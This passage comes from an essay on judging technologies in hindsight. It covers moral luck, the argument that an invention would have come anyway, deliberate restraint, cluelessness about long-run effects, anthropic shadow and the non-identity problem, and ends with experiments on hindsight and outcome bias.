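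Zimmerman takes this further. He imagines two assassins, one who shoots his target and one who cannot fire because a lorry blocks his view, and he thinks them equally blameworthy. By the same reasoning, everyone who would have sold a dangerous product if they had owned the company is as much to blame as the people who did sell it. That is hard to accept, and no historian could identify everyone who would have sold it. Enoch and Marmor also reject moral luck in *The Case Against Moral Luck*. Rolffs rejects moral luck in results, although he thinks Zimmerman's account has problems.

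Hartman takes the other side in *In Defense of Moral Luck*. Alongside the two drivers, he considers two corrupt judges who would both take a bribe, though only one is offered one. He thinks the driver who kills and the judge who takes the bribe are more blameworthy than their luckier counterparts. People usually reject luck in results because they think it unfair to blame someone for what they could not control. Hartman replies that this reasoning applies equally to luck in circumstances and character, where few people are willing to follow it, so there is no principled reason to reject only luck in results. His argument works against people who reject only that kind of luck, but not against someone prepared to reject all three, as Zimmerman nearly is.

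Results may instead matter only as evidence of how careful someone was. Suppose that one driver in ten is reckless and that reckless drivers are ten times as likely to hit somebody. If all we know about a driver is that he hit someone, the chance that he was reckless rises from 10% to about 53%. If a camera recorded exactly how he drove, the collision adds no further evidence of recklessness. On this account, a disaster is an excellent reason to examine a company's files, but the judge should then go by what the files contain.

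This explains much of why we blame unlucky people more in everyday life, where we seldom have the recording. It does not explain the running bath, because the person on the stairs already knows how careless they were and still thinks the result will matter. A defender could call that thought a habit carried over from cases in which results are informative. Psychological experiments on how people assign blame bear on whether this explanation is plausible.

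Zimmerman's distinction between what people are responsible for and how blameworthy they are is the most useful of these answers for judging technologies, and a historian can adopt it without accepting his claim about the assassin who never fires. The historian can then say that an inventor caused thousands of deaths but was no more reckless than colleagues whose products happened to be safe. Hartman would agree on these facts but add that the inventor deserves more blame than the colleagues.

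### Judging an inventor

Whether the act was wrong is a separate question from whether the inventor is to blame. Zimmerman mentions a doctor who throws a cloth over the drugs, reaches underneath and happens to pull out the best one. The patient gets the right treatment, but the doctor deserves to lose their job. The table applies the same distinctions to inventors.

| What the inventor does | Act judged by results | Act judged by the evidence | The inventor |
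|---|---|---|---|
| Tests carefully, and the product does harm that nobody could have foreseen | Wrong | Right | Blameless |
| Skips an obvious test, and the product happens to be safe | Right | Wrong | To blame |
| Skips an obvious test that would have revealed the danger, and the product kills people | Wrong | Wrong | To blame, and responsible for the deaths |
| Tests carefully but makes an honest mistake in reading difficult results, and the product does harm | Wrong | Wrong | Probably blameless |
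| Believes that the product is dangerous and sells it anyway, although the evidence shows correctly that it is safe | Right | Right | To blame |

The fourth and fifth rows show why the evidence view cannot simply be treated as a view about blame. The inventor in the fourth row drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence, so the decision was a mistake, but anyone might have made it. The inventor in the fifth row sold a product that deserved to be on sale, but was willing to poison people for money.

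An inventor can also move from one row to another. One who was blameless when a product went on sale may learn five years later that workers are falling ill, and then has to decide again with the new evidence. The original ignorance excuses the first five years of sales but not later ones. The more people use the product by then, the more effort the inventor should put into finding out what is wrong.

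## The view that it would have come anyway

An inventor whose product did harm can argue, without claiming to have been careful or unaware of the danger, that somebody else would soon have invented it anyway. On this inevitability view, the inventor's choice changed little. The evidence for the view begins with inventions that several people made independently.

### Simultaneous invention

Alexander Graham Bell applied for a telephone patent in February 1876, a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray. Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases. Ogburn thought existing knowledge and tools limit what people can invent and make some next steps fairly obvious. Once people had boats and steam engines, for example, somebody was very likely to combine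 them. He was less sure about the wheel, which people had probably invented only once. But he did not think a list of one-off inventions would prove much, because nobody has a reason to reinvent something widely known.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, collected 264 cases and went further in 1961. He claimed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to have had a single discoverer (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work). For example, the chemist Henry Cavendish made many discoveries that remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) calls discoveries "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. He still thought geniuses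 mattered, because one genius could do the work of many lesser scientists and so speed up discovery.

These lists show that simultaneous invention happens, but not how often, because their compilers were looking only for matches. Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) instead examines about 190 major inventions from a Wikipedia timeline, all made between 1800 and 1970. For 105, somebody else had described a workable version or made a serious attempt, and for 72 (38%), somebody else had succeeded or come close. That is well short of Lemley's claim, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, that independent teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. The true share could be higher, since failed and abandoned attempts leave poor records. It could also be lower, because it is hard to tell whether two inventors really worked independently. Thomas Hancock,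 for example, seems to have started work on vulcanised rubber only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

For ordinary ideas the chance of a second discoverer is much smaller. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, estimates from several studies that scientists have a 2–3% chance of being beaten to a result while they work on it. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea in any given year is p, then the chance that nobody does so for n years is:

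(1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2–3% chance of discovery each year, an idea has a 54–67% chance of still being missing after 20 years. Clancy then supposes that important ideas have a 10% yearly chance because they attract more researchers, which lowers the figure to 12%. The 10% is illustrative, but there is good evidence that important problems attract more competitors. Clancy concludes that the trunk of scientific and technical knowledge would probably have grown anyway, though its branches and twigs might have been different. Discoveries are most likely to be missed when nobody foresees their importance.

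Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's thesis on 12,564 influential papers. They counted papers as versions of the same discovery if later researchers cited each of them in place of the same earlier paper. They found that breakthroughs come in groups, although a few groups are far larger than Merton's statistical model predicts. The test favors Merton's thesis, because two papers can replace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. They also give the double helix of DNA as an example, saying that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed it independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data.

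Potter later asked an AI model, Claude, to estimate when people could first have made each invention. According to the excerpt in (Roughly) Daily's *Great inventions are never, and great discoveries are seldom*, Claude judged that 75% of the inventions made after 1900 had become straightforward within the ten years before they were made. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) gives the aeroplane as a typical case. It needed a light, powerful engine, which put the earliest feasible date in the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. By contrast, the stethoscope and general anaesthesia came long after people could have made them. These dates are an AI model's estimates, and the list includes only inventions that somebody eventually made.

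### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom, in the 2009 philosophy paper *The Future of Humanity*, makes a broader claim about the very long run, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, offers the example of Charles Babbage's programmable calculator, which Babbage envisioned in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991. Sandberg accepts that nobody will ever build every possible machine, because time and resources are finite, but thinks what matters is whether a civilisation could build whatever it needed.

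Even if the conjecture is true, it gives the developer of a particular technology little excuse. It sets no date, so it is compatible with a delay of 200 years. It also concerns capabilities, not particular products. People would surely have found a way to keep food cold without poisoning or burning themselves, but not necessarily by using CFCs. They would have wanted engines that did not knock, but if Pitt is right about refining, they could have had them without lead.

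Sandberg also argues that the order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all eventually arrive. In principle, vaccines could have been developed before long sea voyages began, and Sandberg thinks they would then have prevented the great epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas.

### Answering for the years gained

If a technology would have been developed anyway, its developer is responsible for how much sooner it arrived and for the form it took. Suppose a hypothetical company sells a fuel additive that kills 1,000 people a year for 50 years, until governments ban it. How many of those 50,000 deaths the company added depends on what would have happened without the company.

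| What happens without the company | Deaths without it | Deaths it added |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sells the additive | 0 | 50,000 |
| A rival starts selling it three years later, and the ban comes on the same date | 47,000 | 3,000 |
| A rival starts selling it three years later, and the ban also comes three years later | 50,000 | 0 |
| A rival starts three years later with a version that kills 400 people a year, and the ban comes on the same date | 18,800 | 31,200 |

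If the ban would also have come later without the company, the company changed who died and when, but not how many. This could happen if governments act only after decades of evidence. If the rival version would have been safer, the three years hardly matter. Nearly all the added deaths happen because the company established the more poisonous version, which kept the safer one off the market.

It is rarely certain that a rival would have appeared, so the company's share should reflect the odds. If there is a 10% chance each year that a rival will appear with the same product, and the date of the ban is fixed, the company has brought the additive forward by about 10 years on average, which accounts for 10,000 deaths. If the chance is 2.5%, the average is about 29 years. The defence that someone else would have done it eventually is therefore weak unless a rival was likely to appear soon.

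A few years' difference in when a technology arrives matters a great deal if those years fall in a war, as they did with the atomic bomb, or if the harm lasts. It also matters if people need the time to learn to handle the technology safely. Sandberg adds that the first technology to arrive can set the standard for its successors, attract most of the investment and shape the law, so a small lead can have lasting effects.

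The same reasoning limits the credit people deserve for useful inventions. Someone who develops a vaccine three years earlier than anyone else would have deserves credit for the lives it saves in those three years, which can still be many. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

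### Forgotten alternatives and competition

Historians of technology mostly reject the idea that inventions follow a fixed course. In 1988 Thomas Misa argued that the impression of inevitability depends partly on how closely a writer looks. Those who survey whole centuries tend to conclude that machines determine the course of history, while those who study particular firms or workshops find people choosing between options. Later generations also forget the options that lost. In the first decade of the twentieth century, electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in the United States. *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog, attributes their decline partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring.

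Maas thinks the same forgetting distorts the history of weapons. People remember the weapons that governments built, but mostly forget those they considered and dropped. When historians do notice a dropped project, they may assume it would never have worked, even if the people who dropped it had other reasons.

This reply shows more convincingly that a technology could have taken another form than that people could have done without it. Americans might have gone on driving electric cars, but it is hard to imagine them giving up cars altogether. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary cites the political theorist Langdon Winner's complaint that the scholars' methods are useful for reconstructing past choices but of little help with present ones, where almost everyone outside the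 field still assumes that technology cannot be stopped.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe suggested in 2015 how people's free choices can still produce a predictable result. If a technology gives a state or firm a large advantage, those that refuse it lose ground to those that adopt it, and then have to copy their rivals or risk defeat. This pressure makes some outcomes likely but not certain, since its strength depends on how fierce the competition is and how large an advantage the technology gives.

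Maas's examples of restraint include the limits that Japan's Tokugawa shoguns placed on firearms for about 250 years. The shoguns could keep these limits because for most of that time no foreign power seriously threatened the country. Dafoe's argument therefore supports the inevitability view much more strongly for weapons than for consumer goods such as CFC spray cans, which no country needed for its defense.

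### Cases of restraint

If important technologies were always developed, there should be few cases of people deliberately giving one up. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases. States dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb with about 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up plans to use radioactive dust as a weapon.

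Some of Maas's cases are delays that nobody chose for the sake of safety. Weavers could have used the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving, thousands of years before it appeared in 1733, but nobody thought of it. For centuries English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. These cases still count against the inevitability view, because they show that a technology can be possible for a long time without arriving.

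AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* applies a narrower test. It counts a case as a "resisted technological temptation" only if somebody had a strong incentive to pursue the technology and was held back by concern about harms that would not soon fall on the decision-maker, such as risks to distant people. AI Impacts has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and it lists other cases as plausible but has not looked into them. The table includes both kinds, along with one case from Maas.

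| Case | Why it looks like restraint | Why this is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | AI Impacts values it at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet scientists and campaigners blocked even small experiments | The damage from warming is not yet large enough to make it urgent, so this may be only a delay |
| Nuclear power | Italy banned it, and American safety rules raised building costs about tenfold | Many countries still build reactors, and much of the benefit is better public health, which no company can sell |
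| Deliberate infection in COVID-19 vaccine trials | Researchers ran none until several vaccines had been approved | Manufacturers might not have earned more by selling vaccines sooner |
| CFCs from 1985 | AI Impacts lists them as a plausible case | Manufacturers had already sold them for half a century |
| Weather weapons | Maas credits treaties with ending the American programmes of the Vietnam War | Sandberg describes the technology as limited and unreliable |

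The two collections also classify Excalibur, an American missile defence project, differently. Maas puts it among projects that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts puts it among other missed opportunities, where concern for others may not have been the reason. The group's own main doubt is whether those who could have developed a technology would have gained much from it. A technology can be worth trillions to the world but little to them, and declining it is then no great sacrifice.

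Restraint can also end abruptly. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

We can't tell from these collections how often restraint succeeds, because Potter's list contains only technologies that arrived and Maas's contains only technologies that people delayed or gave up. To find the rate, researchers would have to list the technologies proposed by a certain date, regardless of what happened to them later, and trace what became of each one. One developer's restraint also doesn't always stop a technology. The states that abandoned nuclear weapons reduced the number of nuclear powers, but other states still have the weapons.

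The cases are more useful for showing when restraint is likely. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work if the technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, or a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail if small groups can develop the technology cheaply, the rewards are high and many parties are involved. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, and Sandberg attributes the bans' success simply to low demand. None of the bans that Sandberg examined was watertight.

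### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* urged their colleagues not to create mirror-image bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. They feared such bacteria could evade the defences of people, animals and plants. Some of them had been working towards mirror-image cells themselves. The group thought nobody was likely to make the bacteria for at least a decade, and asked funders not to support attempts unless strong evidence showed that the risks were not extreme. They did not object to research on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

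Scientists discussed the proposal at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Neither the proposal nor the recommendation is binding on any laboratory, and researchers have disagreed about how much of the earlier work any limit should cover.

The case is unusual because people who could have pursued the technology asked for restraint before it existed. But it is not yet a strong test of the inevitability view, since few people have much to gain from making the bacteria. The test would become strong if somebody found a profitable or military use for them.

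### "If I do not, someone worse will"

Developers often add that whoever took their place would do more harm. Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of this argument in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, it will go to a man who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. On the results view, George should take the job. Williams thought this conclusion too quick, because it treats George's deepest commitments as just one more outcome to weigh.

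Even on the results view, the argument works only if a rival is likely enough to go ahead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's version of a technology would do harm worth 60 and a rival's would do harm worth 100. If the developer holds back, the expected harm is 100 times the probability that the rival goes ahead, so developing the technology is better only if that probability is above 60%. If the developer's success would also give the rival a 20% chance of copying it and adding its own harm of 100, the expected harm from developing it rises to 80, and the rival would have to be more than 80% likely to go ahead anyway.

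Developers are poorly placed to judge these figures, because they gain from believing that the rival is both determined and worse. On the evidence view, they owe the public a serious effort to find out whether it is. Even a reasonable belief can be wrong. Szilard feared a German bomb in 1939, but Zachary notes that Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

The argument can also create the race it assumes. If five companies each develop a technology because they believe someone worse will if they don't, the technology arrives even if all five would have preferred that nobody develop it. The worst of the five is wrong to think the others are worse, but probably none of them thinks it is the worst. They would do better to agree to stop, if each could check that the others had stopped.

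When the argument succeeds, it justifies less than developers usually want. It justifies going ahead only if the developer does so more safely than the rival would, and only while the rival remains a threat.

Inevitability also does not settle how much a developer is to blame. An assassin is still a murderer even if a second assassin would have killed the victim anyway. Similarly, a company that knowingly sells a poison cannot clear itself by showing that a competitor would have sold it the following year, though this can show that the world would have been little better if the company had refused.

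## The view that no verdict can be reached

The results view and the inevitability view both depend on claims about a world without the technology. Sceptics think that nobody can know enough about that world to say whether people should have developed the technology. They can accept particular harms and benefits, for example that leaded petrol poisoned children and saved fuel, and still deny that anyone can reach an overall verdict from such facts.

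### Historians against "what if"

Many historians think their evidence concerns only what happened. Michael Oakeshott wrote that the question in history is "solely what the evidence obliges us to conclude did take place". E. P. Thompson, who rarely agreed with Oakeshott, called counterfactual fictions "unhistorical shit". Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, makes a similar case in his book *Altered Pasts*. Sunstein quotes both Oakeshott and Thompson in his review of the book, *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*

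Evans argues that historians work by rules of evidence, and that events that never happened leave almost no evidence to apply those rules to. Long chains of speculation also leave out too many steps, and writers tend to fill the gaps with what they wish had happened. A French admirer of Napoleon published a history in 1836 in which Napoleon went on to rule the world. In 1857 the philosopher Charles Renouvier, an opponent of Catholicism, imagined a past in which Catholicism never became important and Europe was free and peaceful. Someone who dislikes cars could likewise imagine that a century without them would have had excellent public transport.

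Sunstein accepts much of this, and also rejects counterfactuals that change so much that nothing else can stay fixed, such as how Nazi Germany would have done with mobile phones. People who judge technologies easily make this mistake. Nobody can say much about a world in which uranium does not split, because its physics would have to be different, whereas a world in which the US government turned Szilard away in 1939 requires only one different decision.

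Sunstein's main reply, like Schatzberg's, is that claims about causes are already counterfactual, and that Evans makes them too. Evans calls the storm troopers' growing violence the "key factor" in the Nazis' rise, which implies that the Nazis might have failed without it. He also says that historians like to keep adding causes until an event would have happened even without one of them. That is also a counterfactual, and the inevitability view relies on claims like it.

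Evans makes an exception for Fogel's work on railways because, he says, Fogel proposed no real alternative to what happened. This is hard to accept, since Fogel drew 37 imaginary canals on the map. A better reason to respect Fogel's work is that he had records of what boats charged and how far they travelled, which are ordinary historical evidence even though he used them to describe something that did not happen. The historians' objection is therefore strong against speculation without such records, but much weaker against calculations based on them.

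### Effects without end

Even a judge with excellent records can follow a technology's effects for only a limited time. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that our ignorance of long-term effects is overwhelming. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, his argument begins with the claim that many actions affect which people will exist, directly or through a chain of causes. The effects of such actions spread massively and nobody can trace them, so the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

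*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) illustrates how a small act can change who is born. Somebody stops to help an old woman across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, so they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then an effect of helping the old woman. A technology that changes how millions of people travel has the same kind of effect on a much larger scale.

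Greaves rejects the hope of some philosophers that an action's distant effects fade or that the good ones cancel the bad ones. The number of people whose existence depends on the action grows with each generation, and random effects seldom cancel exactly. Suppose a technology brought a known benefit worth 10 and also had 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to do good worth 1 or harm worth 1. The unforeseen effects would typically total about 80 above or below zero, so the chance that the technology did good on balance would be only about 54%.

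Greaves therefore concedes that nobody can know which of two actions had better results over all time. But the expected value of the technology in this example is still 10, because its unforeseen effects are as likely to help as to harm. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which ignoring her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

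Lenman had objected to this kind of reasoning because it assumes that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no reason to favour any of them. That rule can contradict itself. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen, the rule gives a 50% chance that the book is red if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 10% if you list ten colours. Greaves agrees that the rule fails in its general form, but argues that some narrower version must be right, since people need one to judge the toss of an unfamiliar coin and statisticians need one to interpret medical trials.

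This defence changes what a verdict in hindsight means. On the results view, the verdict depends on how much better the world actually went with the technology, and Greaves's argument implies that nobody will ever know this. A judge can offer only a best estimate based on the evidence available now. That is still a judgement in hindsight, because it uses evidence the developers did not have.

Greaves thinks cluelessness is a serious problem when people have real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Its evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save, but saving children also changes the size of the population, and that could matter more than the lives saved. There are reasonable arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad, and these arguments do not mirror each other as the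 two stories about the dictator do.

Most important technologies resemble the bednets. Safer refrigeration, for example, would also have changed how many people survived and where they could live. Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a technology brought a direct benefit worth 100 but may also have caused a harm of 400 as a side effect.

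| Reasonable estimates of the chance that it caused the side effect | Expected value of the technology | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 60 to 20 | Better to have it, on every estimate |
| 10% to 40% | 60 to −60 | None that the evidence supports |

Greaves does not insist on this approach. Perhaps each person should settle on one probability. Everyone would then reach a verdict, though not the same one.

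The discussion note *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which makes the problem worse than Greaves believes. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, replies to Lenman that ignorance of distant effects should trouble those who care about results no more than general doubts about knowledge trouble those who believe in a real world. This reply shows that the results view could still be true, but not how to apply it. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* is more practical, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. A judge may therefore have good reason to think that testing chemicals before selling them works out better than not testing them, even without knowing the full results of any one sale.

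### Only survivors look back

People can examine only histories in which somebody survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the worst disasters look rarer than they are. In their example, a volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity would have only a 10% chance of surviving it.

If the eruption happened on 500 of 1,000 planets like Earth and killed everyone on 450 of them, people would remain on 550 planets. Only 50 of these would have an eruption in their past. If people on all 550 planets pooled their records, they would put the chance of an eruption at 1 in 11, or about 9%, when the true chance is 50%. If the eruption always killed everyone, nobody left would find one in their past, however common it was.

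Ćirković and colleagues mainly discuss natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, but they apply the argument to one technology. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays with far more energy had struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody could have observed any other outcome. Others have made the same argument about nuclear weapons. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a post that disputes the argument, gives its boldest form, that humanity's survival of the Cold War is not evidence of anything. If so, defenders of nuclear weapons cannot cite the decades without a nuclear war as evidence.

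Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that there is any such bias, because the argument for it ignores the fact that survival is itself evidence. Suppose a disaster that kills everyone has a 50% chance of happening on each of 1,000 dangerous planets and a 5% chance on each of 1,000 calm ones. People survive on 500 dangerous planets and 950 calm ones. All the survivors have the same clean record, but 950 of the 1,450 surviving planets are calm, so the survivors should be about 66% confident that theirs is calm, up from 50%.

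Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies the Earth from a safe distance and would have existed whatever happened there. Jill can clearly treat the Earth's survival as evidence that disasters are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows everything relevant that Jill knows, so he should reach the same conclusion. He could not have observed a fatal disaster, but that does not change the evidence he has.

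On this account the arithmetic behind the figure of 5.5 is correct, but the figure applies to a different question. Survivors should expect to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest, but their survival also suggests that the true rate is low. Over a long record the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one. Thomas says that those who see a bias have counted only the first effect.

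The remaining dispute is whether people may treat their own existence as evidence at all. An example from Russian roulette suggests they may. A player picks at random between two six-chamber revolvers, one holding a single bullet and the other five, pulls the trigger and survives. If the player has to fire again, the chance of surviving is 72% with the same gun and 28% with the other. A player who didn't treat survival as evidence would see no reason to prefer either gun.

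But survival over a short period is weak evidence that the risk was low. With a 3% risk of nuclear war each year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be 9%, so the record counts against a risk that high. With a risk of 1% the chance would be 45%, and with 0.1% it would be 92%. The record therefore does little to distinguish a tolerable risk from an alarming one, and historians have to look at other evidence, such as near misses. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them, so any bias would be far smaller than in the case of the collider.

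### People who owe their existence to what they judge

A technology affects who is born, which also makes it hard to say whom it harmed. Derek Parfit, who named this the non-identity problem, asked how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if railways had never been invented. *Persons in Prospect* gives the example of people in the twenty-second century who walk to work and read by candlelight because we wasted energy. They can't complain that we should have saved some for them, because if we had, their ancestors would have had different children and they would never have existed.

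After a few generations, a world with a technology and a world without it contain different people, which undermines comparing the two person by person. A woman born in 1990 may have suffered from lead in the air, but without leaded petrol her parents might never have met. The sceptic can conclude that leaded petrol did not make her worse off.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit separates choices by whether the same people, or at least the same number of people, would exist either way. If the number is the same, a judge can compare how well people live in each world without asking who they are. Parfit had argued in 1984 that it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. If the numbers differ, the judge has to decide whether it is in itself better for more people to exist, provided their lives are worth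 living. Parfit reports that people disagree about this, and some are undecided. A verdict on a technology that greatly changed population size depends on the answer.

The problem is much smaller for harm to people who already exist. A child who was two when leaded petrol reached their town would have existed without it, so the lead made that child worse off. Every later decision by a company or government to keep selling the fuel also harmed children who were already alive at the time.

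In *The View from Here* (2013), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace raises a further difficulty about what people can honestly wish about the past. A girl of 14 decides to have a child whom she cannot look after properly. The decision is a mistake, but later she loves the child and cannot wish that she had decided otherwise. Wallace's *Précis of The View from Here* (2016) calls this the "affirmation dynamic", in which people who are glad without reservation that something exists are committed to being glad of whatever had to happen for it to exist. If someone's grandparents met in a refugee camp, being glad without reservation that this person exists means being glad of the war too. Wallace concludes that, for all we know, our love for particular people commits us to affirming horrific events, which he describes as a modest form of nihilism. A sceptic could add that people who would not have been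 born without the atomic bomb are in no position to wish that it had never been developed.

But Wallace does not think this justifies anything. If a friend breaks a promise to drive you to the airport and the plane you miss crashes, you will be glad, but your friend still should have kept the promise. Likewise, the girl's decision was wrong, even though she cannot regret it. A judge can therefore say that a government was wrong to build or use a weapon and still be glad of a life that depended on it.

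Others doubt that people have to be glad of so much. Reviewing *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books, Nagel suggests that affirmation has a "statute of limitations", so that somebody whose parents would not have met without Hitler need not affirm the Holocaust. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is surprised by how little Wallace does to defend the affirmation dynamic. In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, Wallace (2016) accepts that people could consistently love someone while wishing that the events behind that person's existence had never happened, but thinks most people don't feel this way.

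Attachment to existing people is a poor guide to which history was better. If nobody had invented leaded petrol, different people would be alive today, and they would be just as glad of the events that led to their existence.

### Verdicts that survive

The sceptic has a strong case against claims such as "the world is better off for having discovered fission". Such a claim covers every effect on everyone, including people who would not otherwise have existed, and the reasons on each side are too different for anyone to weigh with confidence.

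Smaller claims are easier to judge. Pitt's view that CFCs did not belong in spray cans concerns one use of the chemical, so we need only compare those cans with cans that contain something else. We can ignore everything that would have been the same either way. Greaves makes the general point in answer to another philosopher, Fred Feldman: we can compare two actions without estimating the total value of either. Pitt's claim also concerns only a few decades, so we can test it against measurements of the ozone layer. Unknown effects on later generations remain, but they give no particular reason to favour either kind of can.

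We can also still reach verdicts about what people knew, and historians such as Oakeshott should find these easiest to accept. Whether a company had read a report on lead poisoning before it went on selling petrol is a question about what happened, and the company's files may contain the answer. What the company could have found out is a counterfactual question, but usually only about what a particular test, which somebody at the time knew how to run, would have shown.

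These smaller verdicts do not add up to an overall verdict, because people choose which ones to make. A critic of leaded petrol can list a dozen true findings about poisoned workers and children, and a defender can list as many about fuel saved and engines improved. Neither list shows whether people should have developed leaded petrol, because neither person has compared the harms with the benefits.

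## Can a judge set the outcome aside? The experiments

On the evidence view, a judge has to work out how likely the harm looked before it happened. The judge already knows it happened, and psychologists have tested whether people can set such knowledge aside. In *Hindsight bias*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff credits Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor with inspiring his work on the problem. Wohlstetter described how people blamed the American naval commander for missing signs of the attack, although those signs were mixed in with many irrelevant ones.

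### How an outcome comes to look likely

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, 367 students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read an ending, which was different for each group, so three of the four were false. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been.

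Students who read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who read that the British won gave them 57%. Students who read that the Gurkhas won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among those who read no ending. Across all the events, learning that something had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also affected which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some defeats.

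Some of the gap could be sensible learning. Fischhoff accepts that a judge who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars should raise the estimate of their chances if they win the fifth. In the second experiment he therefore asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The gap was still 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students tried to guess the answers of other students who had not known the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. This last task resembles that of a historian deciding what a company should have expected.

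People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. So an inventor's claim to have foreseen the harm is weak evidence unless a letter or report from the time supports it.

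Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find the effect, though both also looked at depressive symptoms and may be reporting the same project. Evidence for the bias also comes from other tasks. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, cite studies that found it in surgeons, nurses and voters.

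### When a sound decision turns out badly

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, looked for a different mistake. They gave people the probabilities, so nobody had to estimate them, and asked them to rate only the thinking behind each decision. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead.

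Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated this and other medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The doctor's decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across 140 pairs of decisions that differed only in the result, students rated the successful one higher in 44% of pairs, lower in 9%, and the same in 46%. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the result should count. Seven said it should not, but their ratings still showed the bias.

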